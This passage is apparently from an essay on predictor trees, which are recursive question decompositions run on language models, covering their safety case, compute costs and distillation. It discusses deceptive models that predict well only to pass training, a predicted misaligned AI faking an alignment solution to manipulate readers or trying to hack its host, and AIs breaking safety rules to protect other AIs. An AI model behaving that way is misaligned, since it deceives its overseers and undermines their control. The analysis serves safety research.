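# The compute cost of predictor trees and what distilling them does to safety

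## What is a predictor tree, and what safety is it meant to give?

A predictor tree is a method for using a language model to answer a question that is too hard to ask it directly. A program has the model list the smaller questions a capable person would ask to reach an answer, then repeats this for each smaller question, down to a fixed depth. The model answers the questions at the lowest level, and the program passes those answers back up for the model to combine at each level until it has answered the original question. At every step, the model's task is to predict what a human would write. AI safety researchers became interested in such procedures because they want answers that no single person could work out, and would prefer not to get them from a system with its own aims.

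### Predictors and conditioning

A predictor here means a model trained only to predict data. Language models start out this way. During pre-training, the model receives the opening of a text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The finished predictor takes an opening, called the context, and produces a likely continuation.

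Conditioning is the choice of a context that makes the wanted source the likely one. Consider the line "What can cause a sudden pain in the left arm?" Under the banner of a joke forum, the likely continuation is a joke. In the middle of a cardiologist's lecture notes, it is a list of causes with heart attack near the top. The weights are the same in both cases. The surrounding text is evidence about who is writing, and the output follows that evidence. In symbols, with x for the context, y for the continuation and s running over the possible sources:

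P(y | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · P(y | x, s)

Conditioning works by shifting probability among the sources, the terms P(s | x).

A predictor ranks continuations by how likely they are, not by how well they serve some purpose. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an essay on the safety uses of such models, gives the example of a predictor conditioned on there being a large number of paperclips. The predictor outputs a story in which somebody goes to a shop and buys a lot of paperclips. A story in which a machine converts the planet into paperclips would also satisfy the condition, but it is far less likely.

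*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, gives the fullest account of conditioning as a safety method. It compares a language model's training data to the output of cameras pointed at the world, so a good predictor has to model both the world and how the world turns into text. The user can therefore condition only on what the cameras could show, not directly on facts. A context can carry a careful expert's signature, but it cannot guarantee that the model will predict a careful expert's writing. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it continued with an essay saying that there is no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation), it produced a report announcing a full solution. The change of context changed the predicted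 document, but they could not tell whether the second document was the model's best attempt at the problem.

### Why one large request is dangerous

Hubinger and colleagues think it is dangerous to describe a finished piece of superhuman work and let a very good predictor fill it in. The better the work that the context describes, the more probability a good predictor shifts from human authors to AI authors, and the more its output resembles what an AI would write. For example, a record of an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 most likely came from two outstanding human players, but in 2022, if the play was strong enough, it almost certainly came from a machine.

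That AI may be misaligned, meaning its aims differ from those its makers intended. For example, the context might present a complete solution to AI alignment, dated one year from now. People may have solved the problem in that year, or a deceptive AI may have written something that looks like a solution in order to manipulate whoever reads it. Both explanations are far-fetched, and a predictor has to compare how unlikely they are.

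Let h be the probability, under the predictor's model of the world, that humans produce the text in question, and let m be the probability that a misaligned superhuman AI already exists and has faked it. If these are the only two explanations, the misaligned AI's share of the probability is m / (m + h). If m is 1 in 10,000, that share is about 1 per cent for a text that humans would produce with probability 1 in 100, but about 99 per cent for a text that they would produce with probability 1 in a million.

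The figures are invented, but the argument follows Hubinger and colleagues. Adding evidence to the context does not help much, because a capable enough AI could fake that evidence too, so each further demand lowers h while m stays roughly the same. They conclude that any condition less probable than m will, in expectation, yield the misaligned AI's output. The threshold is lower if such an AI could not foresee what people would condition on, or could not arrange it. This matters even if the predictor is not superhuman. It would be unwise to take advice from a human researcher who was doing his best to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and the same goes for a model of human ability.

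How much weight this deserves depends partly on whether real models track who wrote a text. In 2023 the evidence that they do was thin. GPT-3.5 ended its own article about the future of AI by stating that "an AI writer" had written it, which Hubinger and colleagues found very concerning. But this was one sample from a fine-tuned model, and when they asked at the top of the article who had written it, the model named someone called Sophia.

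Newer work offers stronger evidence. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) had models judge, from a single text, who originated the ideas and who wrote the prose, and found that one text is enough for the strongest models. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models on German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. The models had access to the information that separates human from AI texts, but their answers to the direct question did not reflect it, and several leaned towards the wrong class. These findings need not conflict, since they concern different models and texts. Together they suggest that a predictor may well be sensitive to AI authorship, and that asking it whom it is predicting is not a reliable way to find out.

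### Keeping each request within human reach

A predictor tree is meant to keep h high in every call. Each context describes a person at a desk working on a fairly small question, never a superhuman document, and the predictor predicts what that person would write next.

The idealised version of this is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a woman answers questions with the help of a machine that answers any question exactly as she would with the help of the same machine. She is in effect consulting copies of herself, who consult further copies, without end. Nobody can run HCH, so a predictor tree replaces each copy with a prediction of what she would write, and stops at a fixed depth. Asking the predictor in one call what HCH as a whole would say is different, because that would again be a request for a superhuman text.

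Amplification is one round of such help. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines it as a human answering a question with access to a model M, and writes this as Amp(M). In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), the human asks copies of the model a series of subquestions and then uses their answers to answer the original question. To reduce the human's work, the researchers also trained a "human predictor" to imitate how the human chooses subquestions and combines answers, which is the same role the predictor plays in a tree.

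Distillation means fine-tuning a model on the outputs of a slower procedure, so that one call approximates the whole procedure's output. Christiano and colleagues alternate between amplifying the current model and training it on the amplified model's outputs. The human's breakdown of the question is used only to generate the training data, and the finished model need not follow it.

For example, a town wondering whether to replace its ferry with a bridge might use a small tree with a branching factor of 2 (two subquestions per question) and a depth of 2 (two levels of splitting below the root).

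```
Would the bridge pay for itself within thirty years?
|
|-- What would it cost over thirty years?
|     |-- What would it cost to build?               180 million euros
|     |-- What would upkeep cost per year?           2 million euros
|
|-- What would it save over thirty years?
      |-- How many vehicles would cross per year?    1.5 million
      |-- What would each crossing save?             4 euros
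```

The first call is a splitting call. Its context might be the working notes of a transport economist who has just copied out the root question and written "Before I can answer, I need to know two things". The predictor continues the notes with the questions about costs and savings. Two more splitting calls, one for each of these questions, produce the four questions at the bottom of the tree.

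Then come four answering calls, one for each bottom question. The economist in these contexts has no helpers and simply gives her best estimate.

The combining calls run back up the tree. In one, the notes contain the cost question with its two subanswers, and the likely continuation adds thirty years of upkeep to the price of construction, for a total of 240 million euros. In another, the notes contain the savings question, and the continuation multiplies 1.5 million crossings by 4 euros and by thirty years to get 180 million euros. The last call has both totals in its context along with the root question, and the continuation is that the bridge's savings would fall 60 million euros short of its cost. An economist could have done the work of these ten calls in an afternoon. The method is more interesting for deeper trees, where the whole task is beyond any one person but each step is still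 an afternoon's work or less.

The combining contexts contain text that the model itself wrote, a reuse which Hubinger and colleagues think makes an AI author likelier.

### Five safety properties

The safety case for a predictor tree rests on five properties, each of which would prevent a particular kind of harm if a particular assumption holds.

A predictor tree is meant to be safe mainly because each call predicts a human, not an AI. Where this holds, nothing in the tree is a guess at what a misaligned AI would write, so the tree avoids the danger of the single large request. This depends on the contexts being good enough to make a person the most likely author, and on human writing being safe to imitate. Hubinger and colleagues regard text written exclusively by humans, even unusual humans, as likely to be fairly safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) are less confident. In *Safety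 from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they argue that a model that predicts human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, in ways that nobody specified or controls. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this could explain some of the odder misbehaviour of present systems, such as cases in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect other AIs, though this explanation is still a conjecture. The worry also applies more to some questions than to others. Self-preservation is less likely to affect the answer of a predicted economist estimating the upkeep of a bridge than that of a predicted employee who is about to lose her job over the answer.

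The next property is having no stake in consequences, which means that training never rewarded the model for the effects of its outputs. If the town council badly wants a bridge, rewarding a model for pleasing its users favours an estimate that the council will like. A pure predictor was instead rewarded only for matching text that already existed. This property would prevent steering, where a model gives an output because of the effects that output will have.

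This assumes that a model never rewarded in training for taking its own influence into account will also ignore that influence in use. The sources disagree about this. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* discusses scoring a model only on text that already exists. A model that took its own influence into account would then predict worse, so training would steadily discourage it from doing so. Hubinger and colleagues see no such pressure. The model's predictions never influenced the training text, so the data contain no reward for taking that influence into account and no case in which ignoring it was correct. Two models could make the same predictions on every training text and differ only after training. Asked for next year's share prices, one of them might forecast a decline because the forecast, once people act on it, would cause the decline and so come true.

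The second view seems stronger. Training on old text penalises a model that predicts as if its outputs could have affected that text, but not a model that can tell old text from text its predictions could affect. The property as stated is secure because it is a fact about how training went, but it does not by itself establish the good behaviour that people hope to get from it.

Bengio and colleagues have gone furthest in trying to make that step rigorous. They call a predictor "disinterested" if its training gives it no incentive to favor any of the outcomes its predictions could bring about. They require the training objective and every update to depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior, so that no output of the model feeds back into its training. They then prove a bound on the probability that such training yields a dangerous predictor. They reason that serious harm would take many coordinated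 errors that all understate the danger, that predictors with this pattern are very rare to begin with, and that training gives no direct signal that would select them. The proof assumes this rarity, which they argue for separately, and the bound doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

Their predictor also differs from an ordinary language model in that it assigns probabilities to statements. It does so from data that present what most sources say as somebody's claim and reserve the form of plain fact for such things as direct measurements, proven statements and hypotheses under test. They specify what this labelling must achieve but give no algorithm for it. The model in a predictor tree imitates people, which the labelling is meant to avoid, so their result supports the tree by analogy at most.

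Under the step limit, no single call may require more than a human could produce in that step. This keeps h well above m in the earlier arithmetic. Hubinger and colleagues recommend something close to this, which they call asking for less. They put the outer limit of safe conditioning at what some conceivable human or group of humans could do, and point out that asking for more than the model can deliver adds danger without any benefit.

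Even if each call is very unlikely to predict a misaligned AI, a tree with many calls can be risky. If each call has an independent probability p of predicting one, about 1/p calls are enough to expect one such prediction. With p at 1 in 10,000, the ten calls of the bridge example carry a risk of about 0.1 per cent, while a tree of 10,000 calls carries a risk of about 63 per cent. The total risk is lower if the calls' outcomes are correlated. If the predictor's model of the world already settles whether such AIs exist, it will predict one in all the calls or in none, so further calls add no risk.

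The step limit rests on the assumption that hard questions can be split into human-sized pieces. *Intuition*, an essay on this kind of decomposition, discusses a well-known objection, quoted from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, that mathematicians such as Ramanujan had immediate intuitions about very hard problems, and it is not obvious what subquestions would have replaced those intuitions. The essay also notes that HCH always contains one step that by definition cannot be decomposed, which is what the human does in her own head once she has the subanswers. If the insight has to happen in that step, further splitting won't supply it. This matters for safety because a user whose tree fails on an important question will be tempted to ask more of each call.

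Even when splitting succeeds, a person who sees only one small question cannot tell what the whole task is for, and the step limit cannot fix this. Decent economists or chemists might willingly do every step of a task that none of them would have agreed to as a whole.

A tree also leaves a readable record, because the program passes only text between calls and the final answer depends on that text. If the answering call had put the traffic at 3 million vehicles a year, the savings would come to 360 million euros and the bridge would look like an excellent investment. Anyone who doubted that verdict could find the traffic figure in the tree, compare it with the ferry's ticket sales and rerun the steps above it. This would prevent errors or manipulation that nobody can locate, provided that the text means what it appears to mean and that somebody reads it, or at least a decent sample of it.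 The record doesn't show what happens inside a single call, so it is more detailed when the steps are smaller.

Finally, the predictor's weights are fixed, so running the tree does not change it. A bad answer spoils only the run in which it occurs, and earlier tests of the model still apply. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* raises the possibility that the model predicts a scheming character whose text, if used in further training, pushes the model in a direction that suits the character. Fixed weights prevent this. The assumption is that whoever runs the tree leaves the weights alone and keeps the outputs out of the next version's training data, which is the easiest of the five assumptions to check.

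### The assumption beneath all five

Everything so far assumes that the model is purely a predictor. Good predictions in training do not establish this, because other kinds of model would also make them. Hubinger and colleagues list several. One is an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy and would make a prediction worse now to make later ones easier. Another is a deceptive agent, which has some unrelated goal and predicts well only because that gets it through training. Inner alignment means ending up with a model whose own goal is the one training was meant to give it. If inner alignment fails, all five properties lose their value. A deceptive agent could write whatever served its goal in any slot of the tree, and the result would still look like an economist's notes.

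They argue that prediction is an easier goal to instil than most because it is simpler, though they do not show that language models are inner-aligned predictors. A goal is simple in this sense if a model that already has a good picture of the world needs little extra information to have it. Predicting the next word needs almost none, since nearly all the difficulty lies in the picture of the world, which every capable model needs anyway. Satisfying human preferences needs a great deal, because something has to settle what counts as a preference and how to compute it from the facts. A deceptive model can do without this information by holding a very simple goal of its own and working out during training what its overseers want to see. Deception saves little information if the intended goal is prediction, but if the goal is complicated, the deceptive model may be the simpler one, and training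 that favours simple models may produce it.

The argument is similar if deception depends on the order in which a model learns things. On that account, a model becomes deceptive when it understands the training objective before it has fully adopted it. Because prediction is such a simple objective, there is little room for a gap between understanding it and adopting it. Pre-training also scores the model one word at a time, which does not directly push it towards long-term aims.

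The argument has weak points, most of which Hubinger and colleagues raise themselves. Besides the goal of predicting the next word, a predictor needs a rule for how the world turns into data (the cameras in their analogy) and for how to extend that rule to new cases. The simplest rule may be to consider every possible origin of the data, including simulations run by a hostile AI, which would give such an AI a way to influence the predictions. A deceptive model can work out its rule as needed, but it must carry some way of telling how well its own goal is being met. Hubinger and colleagues think the decisive question is which of these two requirements takes less information, and they answer it by argument, without measurements. A model that predicts humans must also contain machinery for long-term planning, because humans plan, and further training might put that machinery to other uses. *Conditioning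 Generative Models for Alignment* says the reasons for the general expectation that training on prediction yields a predictor are not strong, and that the expectation may well be false.

The simplicity argument is a fair reason to prefer prediction over more ambitious goals when choosing what to train for, but it is not evidence that any particular model turned out as intended. Hubinger and colleagues themselves would like tools for inspecting a model to check this.

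Even if the assumption holds, the tree is slow, because each added level multiplies the number of calls. Distillation fixes this by replacing the whole tree with a single call to a newly trained model. This raises the question of which of the five properties the new model keeps.

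## What does an undistilled tree cost to run?

The number of calls in a predictor tree follows from its shape. Let b be the branching factor and d the depth. The root question splits into b questions, each of those splits into b more, and after d levels the tree has b^d questions at the bottom, its leaves. Above the leaves are 1 + b + b² + … + b^(d−1) questions that the program has to split, the internal nodes, and that sum equals (b^d − 1)/(b − 1). A leaf takes one call. An internal node takes two, one to split the question and one to combine the subanswers. So the number of calls is

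N = b^d + 2(b^d − 1)/(b − 1)

The ferry town's tree, with b = 2 and d = 2, has 4 leaves and 3 internal nodes, so it needs ten calls. A tree with b = 5 and d = 6 has 15,625 leaves and 3,906 internal nodes, so it needs 23,437 calls. Adding one more level raises that to 117,187, almost exactly five times the number.

The formula applies to a full tree, in which every branch reaches the maximum depth and no call needs repeating. If the program lets the predictor answer easy questions early, some branches end sooner and the tree needs fewer calls.

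### Money and operations

Providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Suppose each call reads 1,500 tokens and writes 500. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model aimed at the hardest technical work, lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. A call then costs 3.2 cents, and the tree of 23,437 calls costs about $750. Open models, whose weights are public, are much cheaper. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) lists Qwen-3 235B at 20 cents per million tokens read and 60 cents per million written, so the same tree costs about $14.

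| Depth (b = 5) | Calls | Tokens | Cost, Claude Fable 5.2 | Cost, Qwen-3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 187 | 374,000 | $6 | $0.11 |
| 6 | 23,437 | 47 million | $750 | $14 |
| 7 | 117,187 | 234 million | $3,750 | $70 |
| 10 | 14,648,437 | 29 billion | $469,000 | $8,800 |

Both models are assistants fine-tuned after pre-training, so neither is a plain predictor. The prices are only a guide to what it costs to run models of this kind.

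A person who spent ten minutes on each call would need about 3,900 hours, or roughly two working years, so $750 is very cheap for that much work if the tree's answers are any good. But a single call to the same model costs 3.2 cents, and somebody who can get a passable answer for that will not often pay $750 for a better one. For a rare and important question, even the depth-10 tree might be worth the money, but a depth-13 tree costs about $59 million.

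Two thousand tokens is also a modest allowance for a call. Five subanswers of 500 tokens each would take up 2,500 tokens in a combining call. But giving every combining call 4,000 tokens to read adds only about $78 at depth 6, since only a sixth of the calls are combining calls. The length of each predicted person's reasoning matters more. If every call used ten times as many tokens, in the same proportions, the tree would cost $7,500. Longer steps recover their added cost only if they make the tree shallower. With b = 5, removing one level offsets the cost of making calls about five times as long, though longer steps come closer to the step limit and leave a less detailed record.

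Part of the bill is for reading the same text repeatedly. Ray (2026) notes in *Agent Capsules* that in a pipeline of several agents (models that work through a task over many steps, often with tools), customers pay again in each call for the instructions and context that the calls share. Providers reduce this cost through caching, which means they store the shared opening and charge less for reading it again. Fable 5.2's price for reading cached text is 20 cents per million tokens instead of $8. If 1,000 of the 1,500 tokens read in each call were a shared opening, caching would cut the depth-6 bill from $750 to about $567. Most of the remaining bill is for the 500 tokens the model writes in each call. Anthropic's 2026 rate card also halves the price of requests that customers submit in batches, and customers can combine the two discounts.

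None of this changes how compute grows with depth. At b = 5, halving the compute a tree needs makes room for less than half a level of extra depth, and a fivefold cut makes room for one level.

The same tree can also be measured in operations, which don't depend on prices. A model performs roughly two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter, meaning each weight it uses for that token. Qwen-3 235B uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token, so the 47 million tokens of the depth-6 tree take about 2 × 10^18 operations, compared with 9 × 10^13 for one call. A chip that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish the depth-6 tree in about an hour and a half, and the depth-10 tree in 37 days. Real hardware would probably take longer, because it spends much of its time moving weights out of memory instead of calculating.

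### Waiting time

Many of these calls can run in parallel. Questions on the same level of the tree don't depend on each other, so the program can run a whole level at once. The user then waits for d rounds of splitting, one round of answering and d rounds of combining, or 2d + 1 calls in sequence. If each call takes ten seconds, the depth-6 tree takes 65 hours when calls run one at a time, and a little over two minutes when they run in parallel. The depth-10 tree takes 4.6 years one call at a time, and three and a half minutes in parallel. The shortest possible wait grows linearly with depth, even though total compute grows exponentially.

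That shortest time assumes that all the calls at the widest level can run at once, which means 15,625 simultaneous calls at depth 6 and nearly ten million at depth 10. With a limit of 1,000 simultaneous calls, the depth-6 tree still finishes in under six minutes, but the depth-10 tree takes about 41 hours. On limited hardware, the waiting time for deep trees therefore grows exponentially with depth. Slow calls also cause delays, because a combining call cannot start until all its subanswers arrive. The batch discount is a poor fit when results are needed quickly, because the program must wait for each batch to come back before submitting the next, and a depth-6 tree needs thirteen batches.

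### When the exponential matters less

A tree with one level of splitting needs only b + 2 calls, or seven when b is 5. Practical systems tend to use shallow trees. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system in which an agent can create further agents with the same tools and power to delegate. The system limits the depth to three by default to stop the tree from growing without bound.

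With b = 1, the tree is a chain in which each step leads to one further step. It has d internal nodes and one leaf, so it takes 2d + 1 calls, or one call per step if the program already specifies the steps. The compute is proportional to the length of the chain, but nothing can run in parallel, so the waiting time equals the total running time.

A chain can still be long. *LEAD* (2026) tests models on two puzzles by asking for one move at a time and showing them only the current position. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes 2^n − 1 moves. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces swap places along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. For n = 20, the first puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves and the second takes 440. The compute per move stays about the same in both puzzles,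 so the total depends mainly on the number of moves.

The exponential growth is also less alarming when a tree divides up a fixed amount of material. With b = 5 and one leaf per page, an archive of 15,625 pages needs six levels and about one and a half calls per page. An archive five times as large needs one more level and five times as many calls. The number of calls grows exponentially with depth, but depth grows only logarithmically with the number of pages, so the calls grow in proportion to the pages.

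A tree needs even more compute when it repeats work, which easily happens with reasoning. One of the toy tasks in Christiano and colleagues' experiments is to find the value of one variable from a list of 64 assignments, many of which define a variable by applying a function to two others. Suppose each variable depends on the two before it. A tree that works back from the last variable recomputes the early ones in every branch and ends up with about ten trillion leaves, even though there are only 64 values to find. Christiano and colleagues report that running their decompositions directly as a recursive procedure is inefficient for all five of their tasks. In this example, a program could reduce the number of calls without any training by storing each answer and reusing it. That would help less in a tree of predicted people, because two of them seldom phrase the same subquestion in the same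 words.

A user could avoid the problem by capping the tree's depth, but that would limit which questions the tree could answer. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) compares models that can call themselves on subproblems with models that work in a single context. If the context may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, a model without recursion can solve only problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time. With deep recursion, it can solve any problem solvable in exponential time. Recursion to a fixed depth gains no more than simpler methods, such as summarising earlier work to free up space. Deep recursion gets around the memory limit, but a problem that takes exponentially many steps still takes exponentially many tokens. Capping the depth therefore gives up part of the tree's purpose, which is to answer the hardest questions.

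### Measured costs

The measurements so far come from fine-tuned models, often with tools such as web search. They show how much compute it takes to divide work among calls, which is only part of what we want to know about a tree of plain predictors.

Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, in a chain of about a million moves. Each call received a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position. It returned one move and the new position, which the program passed to the next call. The model's error rate on short responses was around one in a thousand, so a chain with one response per move would have gone wrong after about a thousand moves. To prevent this, the program took at least three responses for each move and kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any response that was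 longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The run finished without errors.

The required lead follows from the error rate. If each response is wrong with probability ε, independently, and the wrong responses all agree, which is the worst case, the wrong answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

ε^k / (ε^k + (1 − ε)^k)

For ε = 1/1,000 and k = 3, the chance of an error is about one in a billion per move, or 0.1 per cent over the whole run. With k = 2 it is about one in a million per move, and the run would fail about two times in three. The lead k needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the expected number of calls grows as s ln s. Meyerson and colleagues needed a little over three million calls to run a million steps reliably, about three times the minimum.

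They also found that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call, since a response then counts as a useful vote only if the whole sequence is right or nearly so. This favours the small steps that a predictor tree already uses. But the chain had two advantages that a tree would usually lack. The program could tell whether two responses agreed by comparing them exactly, which doesn't work for two paragraphs about the upkeep of a bridge. The prompt also included the strategy, so the model never had to decide how to split the problem.

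In a smaller experiment, the same researchers did build a tree. The model split a multiplication of two five-digit or six-digit numbers into two simpler problems, and split those in turn to a depth of five, with votes on the splits and the answers. Accuracy rose with the number of votes, reaching 100 per cent for five digits and 95 per cent for six. A full binary tree of that depth has 94 calls. When an option needs three votes to win, their scheme generates five candidates for each call, which raises the total to 470 calls, not counting the votes. That is a lot of computation for one multiplication, although the tree did outperform the same model working alone.

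Commercial systems are mostly trees with a single level. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's June 2025 account of its research system. A lead agent splits a question among subagents that search in parallel, then combines what they find. Asked to name all board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, this system found the correct answers, but a single agent searching step by step did not. Anthropic reported that agents use about 4 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many as chats.

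The figure of 15 compares a research project with a chat, so it overstates how much compute the tree itself adds. The ratio of 15 to 4 is a better estimate, and suggests that dividing the work takes somewhat under four times as much compute as giving it to one agent. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* supports this with a direct comparison, in which multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks because the agents duplicate context, send each other messages and summarise their results. The extra compute comes with a shorter wait, as one would expect from parallel calls. The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* reports three to five parallel subagents and a 90 per cent reduction in research time on complex questions.

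Dividing the work between agents can also save tokens. An agent that works alone carries everything it has read into each new step. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) measures this by counting each piece of text once for every later step that keeps it in context. If one agent takes 100 steps that each add 500 tokens, the total is about 2.5 million tokens. If two agents take 50 steps each, the total is about 1.2 million, because the second agent doesn't carry the text from the first one's steps. If the second agent needs a 500-token summary of the first one's results throughout, that adds only 25,000 tokens. The saving shrinks if the second half of the work depends on many details of the first.

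In a 2026 measurement, a tree cost less than a single agent. claudefa.st, a website about Anthropic's coding tools, reports the company's figures for BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web that required about 31 million tokens of reading per problem. Claude Fable 5 working alone answered 90.8 per cent correctly at $40.56 per problem. When it planned the work and handed the searching to Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, the pair answered 86.8 per cent correctly at $18.53. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the same comparison as 96 per cent of the performance for 46 per cent of the cost. According to claudefa.st, the comparison reversed on an easier subset of the problems. Much of the saving presumably came from the cheaper model, so the result is weak evidence of what a tree costs when every call goes to the same predictor.

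Deeper trees have performed worse unless the model was trained for them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested a method in which a model treats a long text as data in a programming environment and can call itself on parts of it. DeepSeek v3.2, an open model, had to find one phrase hidden in a long document. Without recursion, it took 3.6 seconds on average and was always right. With one level of recursion, it took 89.3 seconds and was right 85 per cent of the time. With two levels, it took 344.5 seconds and was right 70 per cent of the time.

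This looks like exponential growth, and Wang describes it that way, but the number of tokens fell from about 25,200 at one level to 20,100 at two. In the logs, the model checks answers it already had in call after call, and sometimes loses track of the document. For example, it listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics when it should have looked up some "magic numbers" in the text. In a predictor tree, the program decides how many calls to make, which rules out endless checking but not bad splits or lost context.

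On a harder task, which required classifying and counting nearly every entry in a long list, one level of recursion raised DeepSeek's score from 0 to 42.1 per cent, and a second level lowered it to 33.7. The zero is misleading, since Wang found that in an early run without recursion the model had located the answers but written them in the wrong format. Kimi K2, another open model, scored 86.6 per cent without recursion and 55 per cent with two levels. Each condition had 20 samples and one run, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the second level did not help in any of the four combinations of model and task.

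Training can change this. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models when to delegate. It rewarded every agent in the tree for completing its own task and, in some experiments, also for the success of the agents it created. In a crafting game, where making one item requires first making others, a small model trained on tasks with four to six levels of dependencies went on to solve harder tasks with trees up to ten levels deep. On tasks with independent parts, the trees finished up to 2.5 times faster than a single agent. So deep trees can work, but rewarding this model for results made it a policy, and it lost the safety property of having no stake in consequences.

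### The cost in risk

More calls also mean more risk that one of them predicts a misaligned AI. With an independent probability p per call, the chance of at least one such dangerous sample in n calls is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1 in 100,000, the tree of 23,437 calls has a risk of about 21 per cent. One more level raises the risk to 69 per cent, and at depth 10 it is nearly 100 per cent. Hubinger and colleagues' limit of about 1/p calls is 100,000 here, which falls between depth 6 and depth 7.

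To keep the risk of the depth-6 tree below 1 per cent, p would have to be under about 1 in 2.3 million, which testing could hardly establish. A tester who sees no dangerous samples in n independent trials can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that p is below about 3/n. Showing that p is low enough would therefore take about seven million trials without a dangerous sample, some 300 times as many calls as running the tree itself. The tester would also have to be able to recognise a dangerous sample on seeing it.

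Hubinger and colleagues raise the 1/p limit as an objection to a related plan, in which many separate runs of a predictor each contribute a piece of research. They reply that the risk may be correlated across runs. This works only if p describes people's uncertainty about whether deceptive AIs are likely, and the predictor's own answer is already fixed. If the predictor's predictions leave that question open, each call is a fresh draw and the limit applies.

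In an intermediate case, there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the predictor attributes 1 per cent of texts like these to misaligned AIs, and otherwise it attributes none to them. The average risk per call is still 1 in 100,000, but the risk for the whole tree is now 0.1 per cent instead of 21 per cent. In general, for the same average p, uncertainty of this kind about p lowers the chance of any dangerous sample. But a tree that does go wrong will contain more dangerous calls, about 234 in this example. Real trees are probably correlated to some degree, but nobody knows how much, so a safety case that relies on this correlation depends on a fact about the predictor's beliefs that no one has checked.

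A dangerous sample does not always lead to a harmful answer. Two thirds of the calls in this tree are at the leaves, and a dangerous sample there reaches the user only if it survives six combining calls. It is more serious in a split just below the root, which determines the questions for a fifth of the tree, or in the final combining call, which produces the answer.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest running similar calls several times and taking a majority vote. With three samples for each call and p at 1 in 100,000, the chance that any call in the depth-6 tree gets at least two dangerous samples is about 7 in a million, again assuming independence. The bill triples to $2,250. They point out that the vote helps only if producing a dangerous sample does no harm in itself. It might do harm if the predicted AI tried to hack the computer it was running on. In that case a single dangerous sample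 is enough, and tripling the calls raises the chance of getting one from 21 per cent to about 50. This is less of a worry for a program that only copies text from one context to another than for a system like that of Gandhi and colleagues, which runs the model's output as code.

Voting also requires the samples to fail independently, which they didn't always do in the Towers of Hanoi run. Most moves needed only three votes, but one took 18 because the model repeatedly mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. All the samples for a move start from the same context, and some contexts mislead the model repeatedly. Similarly, if the context of a call in a predictor tree makes a misaligned AI the likely author, it does so for all three samples.

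## What does distillation save, and how?

Distillation moves most of a tree's cost from use to training. Running the depth-6 tree costs about $750 per answer, while a distilled model is trained once and then needs only a single call per question. The method of Christiano and colleagues never runs a tree more than one level deep, so it avoids the cost of training on thousands of full trees, which would make distillation a poor bargain.

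### One level at a time

In Christiano and colleagues' method, a human or a human predictor splits a sampled question into subquestions. The current model answers each subquestion in one call, and the human or predictor combines the subanswers into a label. Training then teaches the model to give that label as its answer when it sees the original question alone. The improved model answers the subquestions for the next set of labels, and so on.

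If the original predictor does the splitting and combining, each label takes b + 2 calls: one to split the question into b parts, b to answer the parts, and one to combine the answers.

In the ferry town's tree, the first round might start with the question of what the bridge would cost over thirty years. The predictor splits this into construction and upkeep, estimates both, and combines them into 240 million euros. Training then teaches the model to give that figure directly, along with thousands of other labels about tunnels, harbours and savings. The second round starts with the question of whether the bridge would pay for itself. The predictor splits this into costs and savings, and the trained model now answers each in one call instead of four. Once the model has trained on the combined answers to many such questions, it can answer the whole question in one call instead of the original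 ten.

Each round therefore adds about one level to the model's effective depth, which is the depth of the tree whose answers a single call approximates. The questions don't have to be split efficiently. Christiano and colleagues point out that the model still has something to learn from even if ten copies working together do only 10 per cent better than one copy alone. Inefficient splitting requires more rounds of training, but the finished model still answers in one call.

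### Labels and break-even

The tree with b = 5 and d = 6 needs six rounds. We assume 10,000 labels per round are enough. The program can take 10,000 root questions and follow one branch of each down to the level just above the leaves, which gives it 10,000 questions at each of six levels. It labels one level per round, from the lowest up to the root questions. At seven calls per label, this takes 420,000 calls and costs about $13,400 at the Fable 5.2 price of 3.2 cents per call. Labelling the 10,000 root questions with full trees would take 234 million calls and cost $7.5 million.

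The number of queries at which distillation has paid for itself is

break-even = training cost / (cost of one tree − cost of one call)

The break-even point here is $13,440 / ($750 − $0.03), or about 18 queries, before the cost of updating the weights. The price per call cancels out, so the break-even point is the same for Qwen-3 235B, whose public weights anyone can fine-tune. With that model, the labels cost about $250 and a tree costs $14. If the labels came from full trees, each label would cost about as much as a query saves, and the user would need about 10,000 queries to break even.

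| Depth (b = 5) | Calls to make the labels | Calls per tree | Break-even queries |
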